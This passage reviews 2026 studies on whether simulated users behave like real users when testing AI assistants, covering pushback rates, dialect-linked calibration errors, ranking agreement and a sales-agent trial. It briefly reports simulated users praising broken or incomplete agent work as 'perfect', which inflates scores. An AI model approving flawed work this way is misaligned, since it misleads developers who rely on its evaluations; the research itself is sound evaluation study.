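In Zhou and colleagues' study, people and simulators had different conversations, so they weren't always reacting to the same messages. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated replies at the same point in the same conversation. Huang took real WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and had models write the user's next message. The main comparison covers 1,777 conversations. This table shows how often the reply disputed what the assistant said or insisted on the user's position.

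| Who replies | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

(The Claude models replied to only about 200 of the conversations, where the rates for real users were almost the same as in the full set.)

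Four of the five simulators objected more than people did, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found, so it isn't safe to assume that simulated users are generally too agreeable. The situations differ, since a customer who wants a refund has reasons to stay polite that someone defending an opinion may not have. Huang's main figures also exclude users who never replied, although leaving can be a way to object.

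Luna's average objection rate was high, but a more serious problem is that it objected equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a position that a judge model considered correct, and 58.1% of the time when the judge considered the position incorrect. Real users objected to incorrect positions 12.2% of the time. In one case, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna refuted the claim it was supposed to hold.

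A simulated user that mainly checks facts might not object to a wrong assumption about a need, because recommending a bedside machine to a light sleeper involves no factual error. But a simulated user with the hidden need in its script can compare every guess with the right answer, and might object more reliably than a distracted person. Huang's study covers opinions that users had stated, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

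The size of the gap between Luna and real users is also uncertain. Language models did all the labelling, and one alternative judge found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. In 21.2% of its replies to challenges, Luna said that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), which didn't count as objecting. If 30–50% of these replies were really objections, the gap would shrink from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

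Real users may leave before the assistant can correct a wrong guess. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes are known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An assistant that starts with a wrong guess would therefore probably get more chances to recover with simulated customers than with real ones.

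### Which people the simulator resembles

Scores on τ-bench, like those on τ-Rec-Books, depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks, with four different models as the user. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

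They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks that failed in all five trial runs with a simulated user to tasks that succeeded in all five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the human and simulated success rates at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, the calibration error is

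$$\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|.$$

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The average for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matched the simulated average, yet the simulation was off by 11.7 points at a typical difficulty level. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so a matching average is weak evidence that a simulator is realistic.

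The agent did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, but the study had only 22 speakers of the dialect in that age group. Something other than dialect may contribute to these gaps, because Seshadri and colleagues recruited Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and White speakers of the comparison dialect. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

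Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the tasks were sorted by difficulty. American participants succeeded in 30.8% of conversations at the hardest level, where the simulated user had failed all five attempts. If the simulated user's true success rate on a task is 20%, it still has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks may have been easier than they looked. The sorting was the same for all groups, so it is unlikely to explain why the error was much larger for some of them.

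The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people, where they blamed the user alone for 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would underestimate how often misunderstandings start with the user. However, the human participants were following a task sheet and could misread it, a source of error that doesn't arise when customers act on their own wishes.

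### Whether the ranking survives

Realistic behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed 351 real work sessions, in which people had agents make things such as apps and designs, with six simulators. They ranked nine agents by the simulated users' reactions and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions in other sessions. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is unrelated to τ-bench. If two rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, and there are no ties,

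$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator had a τ of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 pairs as real users did and reversed the other 6. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users, but its τ was only 0.44, with 26 pairs in the same order and 10 reversed. Both figures may be too high, because the same judge model labelled the reactions of simulated and real users, and any errors it repeated would make the two rankings look more alike.

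Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator and tested whether four earlier methods of checking simulators could detect them. None of the four caught more than six faults, and none detected when the simulated user favoured one agent. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. Simulated users can also do this when no fault has been planted. In one ordinary run, a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner called the result "perfect" when one agent delivered the image files, and again when another delivered only instructions for making them. The researchers' own method caught all ten planted faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves.

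A ranking based on simulated users may match real people's results for one quality but not for another. *KnowSim* (2026) reports rank correlations between simulated and human results from 0.08 to 0.49, depending on the task and what the researchers measured.

### Asking real customers what they need

Visitors to a real shop have their own needs, unlike role-players, who get theirs from a task sheet. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites that randomly assigned visitors to a sales agent called Javo, an agent based on GPT-5.2 or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's human staff instead. Javo asked about needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, human staff in 81% and the GPT-5.2 agent in 61%, even though the GPT-5.2 agent's instructions told it to ask first.

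These figures measure whether the seller asked, not whether it correctly identified the need. Human staff worked on only some of the sites, so their customers may have differed from the agents' customers. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review.

Tannenbaum's results on a sales benchmark, SalesLLM, give a further reason for caution because they differ from earlier ones. In the earlier results, which Tannenbaum cites, models' scores with two different simulated customers correlated at only 0.24. In Tannenbaum's own runs, all five models scored between 0.12 and 0.16 points higher with one customer than with the other on a ten-point scale, so the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly. Four of the five models are Javo or its earlier versions, which may explain part of the difference. The 61% and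 81% are best treated as rough estimates until someone without a stake in the product repeats the trial.

### The case for simulation

Testing with people takes many conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed 495 to cover 165 tasks with one agent. At that rate, comparing nine assistants would take 4,455, and each new version of an assistant would need another 495. Simulations are also easier to repeat. A simulated counsellor can bring the same need to every assistant with no memory of the previous one, while a person who has tried one assistant may already know which machine to buy. The simulated user's script also provides a known right answer.

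Training an assistant with simulated users can also improve it for real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators. They then had 283 people compare the assistants' replies while working on texts such as blog posts. Training with an ordinary model told to play a user made no measurable difference, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. Training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages raised this to 58.1%. This approach may not work everywhere. UserLM, one of the specially trained simulators that did poorly in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' customer service tasks, had learned from the same kind of data.

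Testing with several simulators takes little effort and can reveal results that depend on the choice of simulator. Suh and colleagues found that the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 88.5 out of 100 with that model but 72.9 with the simulator based on real messages. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. If an assistant's lead disappears when the simulator changes, a tester shouldn't expect it to hold with people. Testing with people is still better even when the lead holds across simulators, because simulators can share the same faults.

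Simulations can also help decide what to test with people. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) uses simulated audiences in 12 industry studies to choose designs for live trials. The paper notes that its intervals describe variation within the simulation and don't measure the gap to real users. Ten thousand simulated conversations can therefore produce a narrow interval around an estimate that is wrong for real users.

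A simulator that passes a check in one field may not be realistic in another, so one that passes with shoppers still needs a separate check before anyone uses it to test medical advice. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones in 16 areas of use and finds that realism varies by area. Simulated users generally failed to reproduce the friction that real users bring to a conversation.

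### A check with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulators and then running a smaller set of tasks with people. For need inference, the check could work like this:

1. Choose cases that cover every hidden need and include both easy and hard ones.
2. Recruit people who really have those needs, and have them write down their purpose and preferences before they see the assistant. If a need is too rare, use role-players and report their results separately.
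3. Assign each person to one assistant at random.
4. Run the simulated user on the same cases with the same assistants.
5. Have labellers who don't know which users were human count the events in the table below.
6. Compare the rates, then compare the rankings of the assistants.

| Rate to compare | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted disclosure | facts the user volunteers, out of all hidden facts | mentions the office in the opening message |
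| Disclosure on request | facts the user gives, out of those the assistant asks about | says "an office" when asked about the place |
| Objection to wrong guesses | objections, out of all wrong guesses | "No, it's for work" |
| Objection to right guesses | objections, out of all right guesses | denies that privacy is the purpose |
| Acceptance of unsuitable solutions | acceptances, out of all unsuitable recommendations | thanks the assistant for a machine that stops after an hour |
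| Leaving | users who leave before they get a solution | closes the chat after a third question |

A good assistant may make too few wrong guesses to reliably measure how often users object to them. The tester can then write several short conversations that each end in a wrong guess, and have people and the simulator write the next message. This follows Huang's method and takes less work than running whole dialogues, although people may object more readily when they have nothing at stake.

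A small human sample can reverse a ranking by chance. Suppose two assistants' true success rates are 70% and 60%. With 50 people per assistant, the worse one will come out ahead about 15% of the time, and with 200 per assistant, about 2% of the time. So if the human and simulated rankings differ in a small test, the simulator isn't necessarily wrong.

When the rates differ, the tester can adjust the simulator and see whether the conclusion changes. If people object to 55% of wrong guesses and the simulated counsellor objects to 95%, the program that controls the counsellor's replies can make it accept 45% of them. The tester should use one group of people to set that rate and another to check the result. The estimate only needs to be precise enough to show whether the rate is above or below the point where the conclusion changes. In the example of the guessing and asking assistants, that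 point is 70%. About 95 people, each replying to one wrong guess, would give a margin of error of roughly 10 points around the 55%, which stays below 70% and is enough to conclude that asking works better.
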